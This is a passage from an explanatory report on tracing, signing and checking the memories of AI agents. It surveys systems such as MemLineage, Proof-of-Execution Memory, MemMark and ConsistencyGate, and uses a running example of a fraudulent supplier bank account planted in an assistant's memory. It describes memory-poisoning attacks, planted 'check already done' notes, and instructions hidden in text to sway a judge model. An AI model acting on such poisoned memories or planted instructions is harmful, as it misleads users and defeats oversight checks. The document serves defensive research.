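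On three benchmarks of group conversations, SpeakerMem-R1's best versions answered 47.9%, 69.2% and 61.9% of questions correctly, 3.3 to 12.4 percentage points above the best of the established systems that Zheng and colleagues ran for comparison. With GPT-5.6-luna, however, plain keyword search scored higher than SpeakerMem-R1 on the first benchmark (46.2% versus 42.7%). Removing either the original messages or the structured entries lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks, which suggests that the two hold complementary information.

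None of these figures measures how often the source and owner fields are right. In a separate comparison on the third benchmark, SpeakerMem-R1 had the highest overall score but scored lower than four of the six other systems on questions about people's roles. Zheng and colleagues say role attribution is still a weakness.

### Which memory systems keep such links?

The survey by Wang and colleagues includes seven memory systems in a comparison of provenance-related functions. A rating of "full" means an explicit, documented mechanism, and "partial" means an indirect one or one that covers only some memories. "Possible" means the system exposes the necessary information but doesn't use it for that function.

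| System | Writing | Retrieval | Conflicts | Outdated entries | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | partial | partial | none | none | none |
| Reflexion | partial | partial | none | none | partial |
| MemoryBank | partial | full | possible | possible | none |
| MemGPT | full | full | possible | possible | none |
| LongMem | partial | full | none | partial | none |
| Mem0 | full | full | possible | partial | partial |
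| A-MEM | full | full | possible | partial | none |

The "writing" column does not show whether a system links its entries to sources, so MemGPT's full rating, for example, doesn't mean that an investigator could trace its memories. According to the survey's text, these systems mainly aim for recall, personalisation, efficiency or coherence, and offer limited support for tracing where a memory came from. None has a full mechanism for handling conflicts or checking memories against evidence.

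TierMem, Zep and SpeakerMem-R1, which are not in the table, all link stored information to the original text. In Mem0, a developer has to add the link. So source links are feasible with existing technology, but developers can't assume that a memory product provides them.

Security tools do better in the survey's ratings. Fides and NeuroTaint, which track how data from different sources influences an agent, receive full ratings for both conflicts and verification. But these tools observe the agent from outside. Wang and colleagues note that the tools show how a memory affects the current run, not the memory's history, and that this information does not persist after the session. The investigator in the supplier case needs information from a session that ended weeks before the payment.

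The ratings are a guide to only a selection of systems. Wang and colleagues assembled 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points, and they assigned the ratings themselves without an independent second assessor. They found no benchmark among the 25 entries in their catalogue that tests the complete chain from evidence through memory to action.

### What does it cost to keep the source?

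Plain text takes little space to store. At four characters per token, HaluMem's conversations would take up roughly 640 kilobytes per user, or about 4 megabytes in the padded version. Uploaded documents, embeddings and logs of every retrieval take more space. TierMem's results show that having a model reread the original text uses more resources than storing it.

Privacy is a harder problem because a harmless entry about payment terms may link to a page that also mentions a colleague's illness. Wang and colleagues warn that detailed traces can contain credentials, confidential documents and other sensitive data. They recommend collecting less, restricting access, encrypting records, setting retention periods and disclosing only the parts a reviewer needs. For example, an investigator might see only the lines about the supplier.

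Privacy is a greater problem for systems that record speech. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant for people with memory loss that links every memory to a segment of a transcript. The link lets users check an answer about their own past, which they may have no other way to do. But the transcript also contains the words of people who don't use the assistant. Jawaid and colleagues conclude from a requirements survey and a small pilot study that privacy limits adoption more than accuracy does.

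Jawaid and colleagues also require that deleting a memory remove its embedding, tags, relationships and any citations of it in answers. Early versions of REMORA kept records, embeddings and relationships in three separate databases. If a deletion failed in one of them, the memory could still turn up in a search. The researchers therefore moved everything into a single database, where one operation can delete all the parts together.

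Provenance helps with this kind of deletion because links between entries show what else a source has influenced. If the worker asks the assistant to forget the PDF, the software can follow the links to entry 207 and then to the merged entry 212. It should remove the account from entry 212 but keep the payment date, which it can do directly if each claim has its own source label. If labels apply only to whole entries, it can delete entry 212 and restore entry 130, if it kept that parent entry.

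An unchangeable log conflicts with a request to delete information such as an account number. If TierMem deleted only the summary, the raw page would still contain the number. A later question could lead the agent back to that page, and the write-back step could then store the deleted memory again. Deleting the whole page would prevent this but break the links of every other summary based on it.

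One compromise is to blank out the passage but keep the page's ID, the times, the origin label and a note of the deletion. The other links would still work, and the investigator could see that an external document had supplied the account on 3 March. But the document's wording, perhaps the best evidence of fraud, would be gone. A company could instead keep the original under restricted access for a fixed period, for example until nobody can dispute the payment, but the user would have to wait for full deletion. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a system can remove a poisoned memory without making its history impossible to audit. Signatures and tamper-evident logs make deletion harder, because a legitimate deletion must not look like an attempt to falsify the record.

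## Can cryptography show that a memory has not been altered?

The software's record for entry 207 leads the investigator to the supplier's PDF, but only if nobody has changed that record since. Someone with database access could replace the origin label "external document" with "user's message" after the payment, and the altered record would look genuine. Cryptography can make such a change detectable, but it can't prevent the change or establish whether the entry was true.

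### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, a change to a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. If the investigator has a hash of entry 207 from 3 March, they can hash the current entry and compare the two hashes. A match means the entry is the same as it was on that day.

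Comparing an entry with its stored hash can't rule out tampering if both are in the same database, because anyone who changes the entry can replace the hash too. One remedy is to mix a secret key into the hash, usually with a method called HMAC, so that only someone with the key can compute a valid result. But checking an HMAC requires the same key, so everyone who can check one can also forge one.

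A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The writer signs the entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't produce signatures. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page by the US standards agency NIST, a signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. Chen, Moody and colleagues write in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* that the recipient can also use the signature as evidence to a third party. These uses all require the private key to stay secret.

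### What does a valid signature leave open?

Suppose the assistant's software signs each entry as it writes it. The signature on entry 207 would show that the assistant wrote the entry and that nobody has changed it since, even though the entry was false from the start. The signature covers the finished entry, so it provides no evidence that the extraction model represented its source faithfully.

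Most of the attacks described earlier get the agent itself to write a false entry rather than altering a stored one, and the software then signs that entry with the agent's key. Signatures do stop an attacker who inserts entries directly into the database without a registered key, which is roughly AgentPoison's method.

Signing the origin label together with the text protects the label from later changes, even if the software recorded the wrong label.

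### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Separate signatures don't reveal that someone has deleted an entry, because the remaining signatures are all still valid. A hash chain fixes this by including the previous record's hash in each new one:

cᵢ = H(dᵢ ‖ cᵢ₋₁)

Here dᵢ is the new record, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. If someone changes or removes the third record, the fourth record's hash no longer matches. They could recompute every later hash to hide the change, unless the chain uses a secret key or someone has kept a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. The copy also reveals deletions at the end, which leave a shorter but valid chain.

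Checking a chain from the start takes longer as the chain grows. A Merkle tree makes it much quicker to check a single record. The software hashes each record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, called the root, remains.

Take a log of eight memories, d₀ to d₇, in which entry 207 is d₅. The investigator has the entry and a trusted copy of the root. To prove that the entry is in the log, the log's operator supplies three hashes: h₄, h₆₇ and h₀₁₂₃. (The numbers show which memories each hash covers.) The investigator then computes:

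1. h₅ = H(0 ‖ d₅)
2. h₄₅ = H(1 ‖ h₄ ‖ h₅)
3. h₄₅₆₇ = H(1 ‖ h₄₅ ‖ h₆₇)
4. root = H(1 ‖ h₀₁₂₃ ‖ h₄₅₆₇)

If the result matches the trusted root, the log contains this exact entry. The three supplied hashes are called siblings because each is the other half of a pair, and together they form an inclusion proof. The 0 and 1 at the start stop anyone from passing off an inner hash as a memory. Each extra level doubles the tree's capacity but adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of about a million memories (2²⁰ = 1,048,576) needs twenty sibling hashes, or 640 bytes.

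This construction comes from *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), also known as RFC 6962, which defines a protocol for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Stradling, 2021) describes its replacement. The original protocol also defines a consistency proof, which shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Someone who saved the root when the example log had four memories already has h₀₁₂₃, so they need only h₄₅₆₇ to confirm that the first four are unchanged.

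Both proofs require a root that the operator can't replace without detection. Otherwise, the operator could rebuild the whole tree around a false entry or show different versions to different people. Public logs counter this by letting people compare roots. Laurie and colleagues point out that such a log doesn't prevent anyone from issuing a bad certificate, but it lets the people affected discover it. Similarly, a log of memories can contain a false entry, and it will lack any entry the software never submitted.

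### MemLineage: signatures plus a record of influence

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) combines signatures and a Merkle log with lineage. Each writer, or "principal", has its own key pair, whether it is the user, the agent, a tool or an external source. The signature covers the memory's text and its provenance fields, including its trust level and the earlier memories it came from. When the agent retrieves an entry, the software discards it if the signature is invalid or the log can't supply an inclusion proof.

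To delete an entry, the software adds a signed deletion notice to the log and leaves the original hash in place. This hash covers only the entry's ID and signature. So it seems possible to erase bank account details from the store and still prove that the entry existed, though Ouyang and Hou don't test this.

MemLineage also keeps a graph of influence. Whenever the agent writes a memory c, the software draws an edge to it from each memory p that was in the model's context. The edge has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much p influenced c. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted content to 3 for external content, with 1 and 2 for memories derived from trusted and untrusted content. The new memory's level is

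trust(c) = max over all parents p of 𝟏[w(p, c) > τ] · trust(p).

The bracket equals 1 if the weight is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so a memory takes the worst level among the parents that strongly influenced it. For example, entry 212 merged the worker's payment date (level 0, weight 0.8) with the account from the PDF (level 3, weight 0.6). If τ is 0.3, both parents count and the entry gets level 3. Adding trusted parents would not lower that level, because the rule takes the maximum.

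Ouyang and Hou prove that distrust reaches the end of any chain whose edges are all above the threshold, whatever its length. This holds because each of these edges passes on at least its parent's level of distrust. Before a payment or another sensitive action, the software checks which memories supplied the action's details and can refuse the action if any of them is untrusted. The agent can still use an untrusted memory to answer a question.

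### How did MemLineage perform?

The main test compares MemLineage with no defence and with signatures plus a log but no lineage. It uses three workloads:

- **AgentPoison-style:** The attacker plants an entry under a key that the system doesn't recognise.
- **MemoryGraft-style:** The attacker gets a false record of past experience stored under the agent's own key.
- **Sleeper via derivation:** The attacker plants text in an outside source. The agent summarises it, stores the summary under its own key, and later acts on it.

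| Defence | AgentPoison-style | MemoryGraft-style | Sleeper via derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures and log | Attack fails | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| MemLineage | Attack fails | Attack fails | Attack fails |

Signatures failed in both cases where the agent's own key had signed the entry. However, this result comes from a deterministic test harness, which runs scripted attacks against a scripted agent without calling a language model. Every influence edge had a weight of 1.0, so none could fall below the threshold. The test confirms that the software follows its rule when the graph is complete, but it doesn't measure how often real attacks would succeed. The thousand identical reruns that Ouyang and Hou report add no information about that rate.

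In a two-session version with real models, the agent summarised an external supplier document and later recalled the summary. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials (25%) and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10 (20%). With MemLineage, neither did so. Because the samples are small, the true rates with MemLineage could be as high as 16% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.2 never attempted the action, even without a defence.

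Blocking an attack doesn't complete the user's task, so Ouyang and Hou also tested ways to recover. They used six combinations of a banking task and an attack from AgentDojo, and set up the agent to trust instructions in tool results. The table compares three responses to an untrusted payment.

| Response | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
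| Refuse the payment | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 |
| Remove the untrusted text and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 31 |
| Replace the untrusted details | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 |

With the last method, the software replaces the attacker's account or amount with the one on a trusted bill, or refuses if there is no such bill. In a separate scripted test of 13 legitimate actions whose context also contained untrusted text, this method completed 9, while a rule that blocked every action in such a context completed none.

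The AgentDojo results depend on the benchmark supplying the correct bill details as the trusted source. A real company would need to have a reliable record of each supplier's account before an attack. AgentDojo also has no memory between sessions, so these runs test the final check but not the influence graph.

Writing a signed entry took a median of 0.21 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved entries took 0.72 milliseconds. Both times are negligible compared with a model call. Creating an inclusion proof took 0.016 milliseconds for a log of 16 entries and 0.3 milliseconds for 256. The time increased 18-fold while the proof only doubled in length, which suggests that the software rehashes much of the tree each time. These figures exclude the extra model call that one method of estimating influence needs for every write.

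### The influence scores are the weak point

Influence weights are estimates, unlike signature checks, which either pass or fail. Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to get them. The simplest gives weight 1 to every memory that was in the context. It misses no recorded parent, but it has the problem described in the last section, where one web page makes every later entry suspect. The second uses another language model to estimate how much each parent contributed. The third reads the attention values inside the main model, which requires access to the model's internals, and the paper reports no results for it.

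A judge can underestimate an important parent. The assistant's long summary of the month's work may include only one line from the supplier's PDF. A judge could reasonably give the PDF a weight of 0.2, even though that line contains the bank account. If the threshold is 0.3, the formula ignores that edge. If no other parent is above the threshold either, the formula gives the new memory level 0, and the software treats it as fully trusted.

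The risk grows with the number of rewrites. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge with weights of 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22, each 30% lower than the one before. The table shows whether the distrust reaches the last memory.

| Threshold | 1 rewrite | 2 rewrites | 3 rewrites | 5 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
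| 0.9 | No | No | No | No |

A developer who tested only one rewrite might choose 0.5 and lose the label at the third rewrite. These weights come from a script, so nobody yet knows how a real judge's scores would change over several rewrites.

An attacker can also target this gap. The judge has to read the untrusted text, which may contain instructions to give a low score. MemLineage passes the text as quoted data with an instruction to ignore any instructions in it, but Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that some risk remains. MemLineage also cuts each text off at 2,000 characters, so the relevant line of a long PDF may never reach the judge. If the software doesn't record a parent, there is no edge to score, and the harmful action went ahead in the scripted test of this case.

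Stricter settings stopped the scripted versions of these attacks. These settings count every edge with a positive weight, lower the threshold for repeated summaries, and block sensitive actions based on a memory with no recorded parents. The last setting also blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had saved directly. A later section covers Louck's more general, formal argument against relying on lineage and his alternative.

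### Proof-of-Execution Memory: did the action take place?

Memories that make claims about what the agent has done can be checked without tracing who influenced them. The preprint *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) studies an attack that plants a note that a safety check is already complete. The agent reads the note as its own and skips the check. The attacker controls a plugin that has permission to write memories, so the note carries a valid signature.

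Proof-of-Execution Memory, or PoEM, keeps a separate ledger of safety checks that actually ran. Only the code that carries out actions can write to it. Each event contains the action a, its subject x, the step number s and the previous event's code p, and a secret key k protects them all:

mᵢ = HMACₖ(aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ pᵢ), where pᵢ = mᵢ₋₁

When the agent tries to skip a check, the software verifies this chain and looks for an event with the same action and subject. If it finds none, or if the chain is broken, the agent has to run the check, regardless of how the memory is worded.

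Rahman and Kim tested this with three tasks: adding a medical record, answering a question and completing a purchase. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of attacks reworded to avoid suspicious phrases. For the comparison, Rahman and Kim rebuilt SENTINEL, a filter that looks for such phrases.

| Model | No defence | SENTINEL | Signatures | PoEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
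| GPT-4o-mini | 99 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 43 | 44 | 0 |

Signatures gave no protection. Always running the check also stopped every attack, but it meant the agent could never skip a check it had already done. PoEM let the agent skip a check whenever a genuine event supported doing so. It also withstood a forged ledger event, a real event about a different subject, and a note claiming the source was exempt from checking.

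The zeros follow almost directly from the design, because the attacker can't write to the ledger and the software can't skip a check unless the ledger contains an event. The guarantee covers only the decisions that developers connect to the ledger, and it fails if the attacker obtains the key. An old event stays valid indefinitely, even if the data has changed since. Events, as described, don't record a check's outcome, so a check that found a problem could still justify skipping the next one.

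The supplier entry is a claim about a past practice, so a similar ledger of payments could have exposed it. In early March, the ledger would have contained no payment to the new account. Rahman and Kim did not test this kind of check, and it would have worked only until the fraudulent payment was made, because the ledger would then have contained a real payment that matched the entry.

### MemMark: which system wrote this store?

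Sometimes the investigator has only a copy of the memory store, because the logs are missing or the suspect controls them. *MemMark* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with a watermark, a signal hidden in the choices a memory system makes as it writes. For example, a system can often store either "likes oat milk" or "prefers oat milk" without any loss. There may also be several old entries that it could reasonably update or link to.

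MemMark has the model generate four options with a probability for each, then uses a secret key to choose among them. In a simplified example with two options, "likes" has a probability of 60% and gets the numbers 0 to 5, while "prefers" gets 6 to 9. The hidden message supplies a number, say 3, and the key and the context supply a shift, say 4. The sum is 7, so the system stores "prefers oat milk". (Sums above 9 start again from 0.) The shift looks random to anyone without the key, so each option still comes up with the probability the model assigned it. Someone with the key can repeat the calculation and recover the message, which was 40 bits long in the tests.

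The system also stores a record of each choice next to the memory and protects these records with a Merkle tree and a signed root for each session. Even the "snapshot-only" check needs this extra data, because a verifier with only the text of the memories would have nothing to replay.

Zhang and colleagues tested MemMark on the memory systems A-MEM and Graphiti. With an intact copy of the store, they recovered all 40 bits, compared with 15% using a wrong key. With an external log that had lost half its records, they recovered 51%. Answer quality hardly changed on average (F1 was 0.280 with the watermark and 0.282 without it), but it rose on A-MEM and fell on Graphiti.

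Zhang and colleagues also simulated nine kinds of interference, most of which altered or removed the records of choices. Altered records no longer matched their hashes, and removed ones left gaps in the tree. On A-MEM, the recovered share of the message fell to 47% on average at the highest level of editing. It stayed at 100% after deletions, though this counts only the surviving records. They did not test every way an informed attacker might remove the evidence while keeping the memories useful.

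A successful check would suggest that the company's own memory system wrote the supplier entry and that nobody added it to the copy later. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a check doesn't guarantee that a memory is true or safe. Someone would still have to compare the entry with the chat and the PDF to see whether they support it.

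## How can a memory be checked against its source before it is stored?

To find out whether the supplier entry is justified, a person or program has to compare it with the chat and the PDF. The best time is before the software saves it, while the source is still available and no later session has relied on the entry. The four checks, in roughly increasing order of difficulty, are whether the cited passage exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the right person said it, and whether the claim is true.

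The table shows how these checks apply to the stored entry and to a more accurate one that the extraction model could have written from the same PDF.

| Check | "User pays this supplier at the new account" | "The supplier has a new account for payments" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited passage exist? | Yes, in the assistant's summary | Yes, in the PDF |
| Does it support the claim? | No, it contains a request for payment but no evidence that the user pays there | Yes |
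| Did the right person say it? | No, the entry names the worker as the speaker | Unclear, because anyone could have put the supplier's name on the PDF |
| Is the claim true? | No, the worker has never paid into this account | No, the account belongs to a fraudster |

The second entry accurately records a fraudster's false claim from the source document. It passes the first two checks, and a better extraction model would only copy the claim more accurately.

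Part of the third check is easier than the second. Software can find the message that contains the quoted words and compare its role with the speaker named in the entry. The supplier entry would fail because its quote comes from the assistant. This check is also needed for HaluMem's distractors, which come from the assistant. But a message's role can't show who wrote a document the user uploaded.

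### Looking for the quoted words

*SodaMem* (Wan, Wu and Lyu, 2026) requires the extraction model to return, with each candidate fact, the supporting text from the conversation and the IDs of the passages it used. Ordinary code then looks for those passages in the message the fact supposedly came from and discards the candidate if they aren't there.

This check removes an invented job unless the model attaches a real but irrelevant quote to it. The code checks only the quote, not whether it supports the fact, so the supplier entry could pass with the sentence about the new account as its quote.

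In the best of three runs, SodaMem answered 92.8% of the questions correctly on LongMemEval-S, a 500-question version of LongMemEval. The median was 90.6%. The same model wrote and graded the answers. Wan and colleagues did not test SodaMem without the passage check, so the score doesn't show how much the check contributes.

EGMemory, a memory system for group conversations, applies a similar check to changes as well as to new facts. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Propose, Verify, Commit*, divide each write into three steps:

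1. **Propose:** The model searches the existing entries and submits an update. The update states the topic, how the message relates to what is already stored, a quote containing any new value, and the entry to revise, if there is one.
2. **Verify:** Code checks that the new value overlaps with the wording of the source message, and that the entry to revise exists.
3. **Commit:** Code saves the message with its speaker and time. If the message revises an older entry, the older one stays in the store as history.

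For example, Alice writes "4 pm instead" about a review planned for 3 pm. The code finds "4 pm" in her message and 3 pm in the store, so it accepts the change. It would also accept the fraudster's account number if the assistant's summary contained it and the store held the old one. The code checks that there is an entry to replace, but not that the source of the new value has the right to replace it.

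Lu and colleagues tested EGMemory without this verification. On GroupMemBench, a set of 745 questions about long group chats, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.9%, or about 17 questions. The lower score is within the full system's 95% confidence interval (64.8% to 71.4%), so the difference could be due to chance. The test also measured only the accuracy of answers, not how many false entries were stored, which the check is meant to reduce.

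Although EGMemory checks entries before storing them, it correctly declined to answer 79.1% of the questions that had no answer, the lowest share of the six memory systems compared. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that the overlap check can reject a genuine change described in very different words and accept a false one that reuses the right words.

### Does a matching quote mean the claim is supported?

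The best evidence on this comes from QEMem, though it checks quotes when an agent retrieves memories, not when it stores them. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model turns retrieved memories into evidence cards, each with a claim, a source reference and a verbatim quote. Code compares each quote with its source and flags the card if they don't match, but keeps the card. Li and colleagues state that this establishes only whether the quote is faithful, not whether the claim follows from it.

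They measured both on LoCoMo. Code checked the quotes on more than 10,000 cards from each of two models, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether the cited source supported the claim in a sample of 144 cards per model. The figures are percentages, and the last two rows are estimates for all cards.

| Result | Cards by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cards by Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Quote matches exactly | 82.7 | 95.9 |
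| Quote matches after normalising the text | 85.5 | 97.7 |
| Source fully supports the claim | 59.6 | 67.0 |
| Source does not support the claim or contradicts it | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Almost all of Opus's quotes were genuine, but the source fully supported only about two thirds of its claims. The sample was small, so the true share could be from 57% to 77%. Most of the remaining claims had the central fact right but added a detail that the source didn't establish, often a date or a name. Other errors included attributing a statement to the wrong speaker and merging facts from different sources. Opus also judged its own cards in half of the sample, which may have inflated the results.

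Some cards quoted a memory system's summary of a conversation instead of the conversation. A match then shows only that two pieces of model-written text agree. The supplier entry has the same weakness if its source link leads to the assistant's summary instead of the PDF.

QEMem answered 91.4% of LoCoMo questions correctly with Opus, but the evidence cards contributed little. Adding the cards, together with the quote check and extra source text, raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points with Haiku and lowered it by 0.3 with Opus. Li and colleagues did not test the quote check separately.

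### Asking a model to score the support

Code can find a quote, but deciding whether it supports a claim usually takes a language model. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, ask a model K times how strongly a source context c supports a candidate memory m, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system stores the memory if the average score reaches a threshold τ:

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K ≥ τ

They recommend K = 5 and τ = 0.7. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the supplier entry scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.56, which is below τ, so the system rejects the entry. The faithful extract could score 1.0 every time and enter the store.

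To test this, Zhang and Li took true facts from two sets of long conversations, LoCoMo and Multi-Session Chat (MSC), and changed one detail in a copy of each. For example, they changed "Sweden" to "Germany" in "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago". They also created a synthetic test with short, unambiguous source texts. Half of the candidate facts in each test were false, so a system that stored everything would have 50% false entries. The table shows the results in percent.

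| Model | LoCoMo: false entries | LoCoMo: true facts kept | MSC: false entries | MSC: true facts kept | Synthetic: false entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 34.1 | 58 | 36.7 | 93 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 18.9 | 60 | 26.9 | 93 | 3.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 29.7 | 52 | 40.0 | 95 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0 | 68 | 32.1 | 93 | 0.2 |

For Qwen on LoCoMo, the gate rejected 35 of the 50 false statements, but it also rejected 21 of the 50 true ones. On MSC, it kept almost all the true statements, but it also kept 22 of the 41 false ones.

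The synthetic results are much better, but Zhang and Li treat them as an upper limit. Some of the false facts in the synthetic test contained an added clause that openly contradicted them, and the model that generated the test came from the same family as one of the checkers.

The conversation tests also gave the gate an advantage, because Zhang and Li had already stored the true version of each fact and the gate searched the store for supporting context. It could compare "Germany" with an existing entry for "Sweden", whereas real conversations often bring up facts that have no earlier entry. This setup also hid the harm of rejecting true facts. The test agent could still answer questions from the copies already in the store, but a deployed agent could lose those facts permanently.

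Many of the rejected facts were implicit or spread over several messages, so Zhang and Li recommend the gate mainly for memories from documents and tool results, where the evidence is in one place. However, an outsider can plant evidence in documents.

### Scoring an entry's usefulness

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, include support from the source as one of five factors in a broader score:

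S(m) = w₁U + w₂C + w₃N + w₄R + w₅T

U is the memory's expected usefulness, which a language model estimates. C is confidence, N is novelty compared with existing entries, R is recency, and T is a rating for the type of information. Each factor ranges from 0 to 1. The weights w₁ to w₅ are learned from examples and add up to 1. The system stores a memory if S(m) reaches a threshold, which was 0.55 in the main test.

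The confidence factor measures how many words the memory shares, in the same order, with the most similar message in the conversation. It is fast to compute but can miss negation, because "User pays at the new account" and "User never pays at the new account" share almost all their words.

The system achieved an F1 score of 0.583 on LoCoMo. It kept 97.2% of the memories worth keeping, but only 41.7% of what it stored was worth keeping. Removing the confidence factor lowered F1 by 0.015, while removing the type rating lowered it by 0.107. The labels marked which memories were worth storing, not which were true, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the system keeps out false memories.

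The overall F1 score is also inconsistent with the scores for the test's personal and professional conversations, which were 0.482 and 0.338. It is higher than both, but it would have to lie between them if all three scores came from the same decisions.

The supplier entry would probably score highly under this scheme because it is recent, potentially useful, and worded like a stable preference, a type that gets a high rating. When a new memory conflicts with an existing one, the system merges the two and replaces the old entry if the new one has a higher score. The recency score halves about every 69 hours, so this rule may favour a fraudster's new account over one the company has used for years.

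### Conflicts and risk scores

MOSAIC, described earlier, can flag a conflict for a person to review. Security company Forcepoint proposes something similar in Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), as part of a risk score for each new memory. The score starts with the reputation of the source and adds points for four warning signs:

| Warning sign | Points | Does it apply to the supplier entry? |
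|---|---|---|
| Wording meant to influence future sessions, such as "from now on" | 30 | No |
| A contact, domain or vendor that the organisation has not dealt with before | 30 | Probably not, since the supplier is known |
| A conflict with an existing memory | 40 | Yes, if the store holds the old account |
| A sensitive subject, such as banking details | 20 | Yes |

The entry would get 60 points if the store held the old account and 20 if it didn't, before any adjustment for the source. Depending on the score, the system could reject the memory, quarantine it, ask the user to confirm it, or mark it as untrusted. A conflict always leads to a request for confirmation, which is safer for payment details than automatically keeping the newer entry.

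Forcepoint sells security products, and Faizan gives no measured results. The sample code uses different rules from the proposal and scores memories when the agent retrieves them. It treats any unconfirmed memory containing the word "support" as risky, so it would block a harmless note that IT support is on the third floor.

Conflict checks, like MOSAIC's check, miss false claims about new subjects. Once a false entry is stored, they can also flag its correction as a conflict, much as the majority filter in the feedback-loop experiment blocked corrections.

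### How many good memories does a checker reject?

Even an apparently accurate checker can reject mostly good memories if bad ones are rare. Take an illustration with invented numbers, in which an agent produces 1,000 candidate memories and an attacker has poisoned 5 of them. The checker catches 90% of the poisoned memories and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones:

5 × 0.90 = 4.5 poisoned memories caught

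995 × 0.05 ≈ 50 good memories flagged

Only about 8% of the flagged memories are poisoned. The next table shows how this share changes with the checker and the number of bad memories.

| Checker | Bad memories in 1,000 | Bad memories caught | Good memories flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 5 | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 5 | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
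| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 400 | 360 | 30 | 92% |
| Same rates as ConsistencyGate with Qwen on LoCoMo | 5 | 3.5 | 418 | 1% |

The row with 400 bad memories is closer to ordinary extraction errors, since the older systems in HaluMem had an accuracy below 62%. So a checker can be worthwhile against extraction errors and still be a poor detector of rare attacks. Tests in which half of the candidates are false, such as Zhang and Li's, make a checker's decisions look more reliable than they would be when attacks are rare.

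The illustration may also overstate how many poisoned memories a checker would catch. If all five were faithful extracts from dishonest documents, a checker that looked only for support in the source would catch none of them and would still flag about 50 good memories.

### Asking the user

The office worker could settle the matter by calling the supplier. User confirmation is therefore attractive for the hardest check, but only if the worker thinks about the question. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

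The available evidence concerns commands run by a coding agent, not memories. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those commands are probably safe, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the website Hyrax, a secondary source for Anthropic's results, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic used these results to support making that classifier the default, so an independent test might give different figures.

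If the checker in the first row of the table sent every flagged memory to the worker, the worker would get about 54 questions, 4 or 5 of them about poisoned memories. If the worker caught these at the rate at which the testers caught dangerous commands, they would stop fewer than one on average. People may react differently to a question about a bank account than to one about a command.

Asking users less often may help. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that developers read plans more carefully than individual prompts. A memory system could similarly ask only about subjects where a mistake would have serious consequences, or present a few related entries together.

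When an agent asks a user to confirm a memory, the question should include the source and any relevant history. For example, it could say, "A PDF you uploaded today gives a new bank account for this supplier. You have not paid into it before. Have you confirmed it with the supplier?" This is better than "Save that you pay this supplier at the new account?", which sounds routine. The software can fill in the source and payment history from its records, so that a mistake by the extraction model doesn't carry over into the question.

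The software must also enforce the confirmation, because telling GPT-5.5 to wait for the user's approval barely helped in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. An ordinary "yes" in the chat is not enough, because it could set off a conditional command. A separate button tied to the exact text of the entry would avoid this ambiguity.

### When the checker shares the extractor's blind spots

In Zhang and Li's conversation tests, the same model extracted the facts and scored them. Having a model score its own extractions repeatedly does little to correct its misunderstandings. On the synthetic data, increasing the number of scores from one to ten reduced Qwen's share of false entries only from 6.9% to 5.6%, and Llama 3.3's stayed at 0.2%. Averaging evens out random differences between scores, but a model that misreads a sentence the same way every time will keep giving the same wrong score.

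A checker model from another company may make different mistakes, but it can't supply missing information. If both models see only the chat, neither can detect that the new account came from a PDF. Like MemLineage's judge, the checker can be manipulated by instructions in the text it reads.

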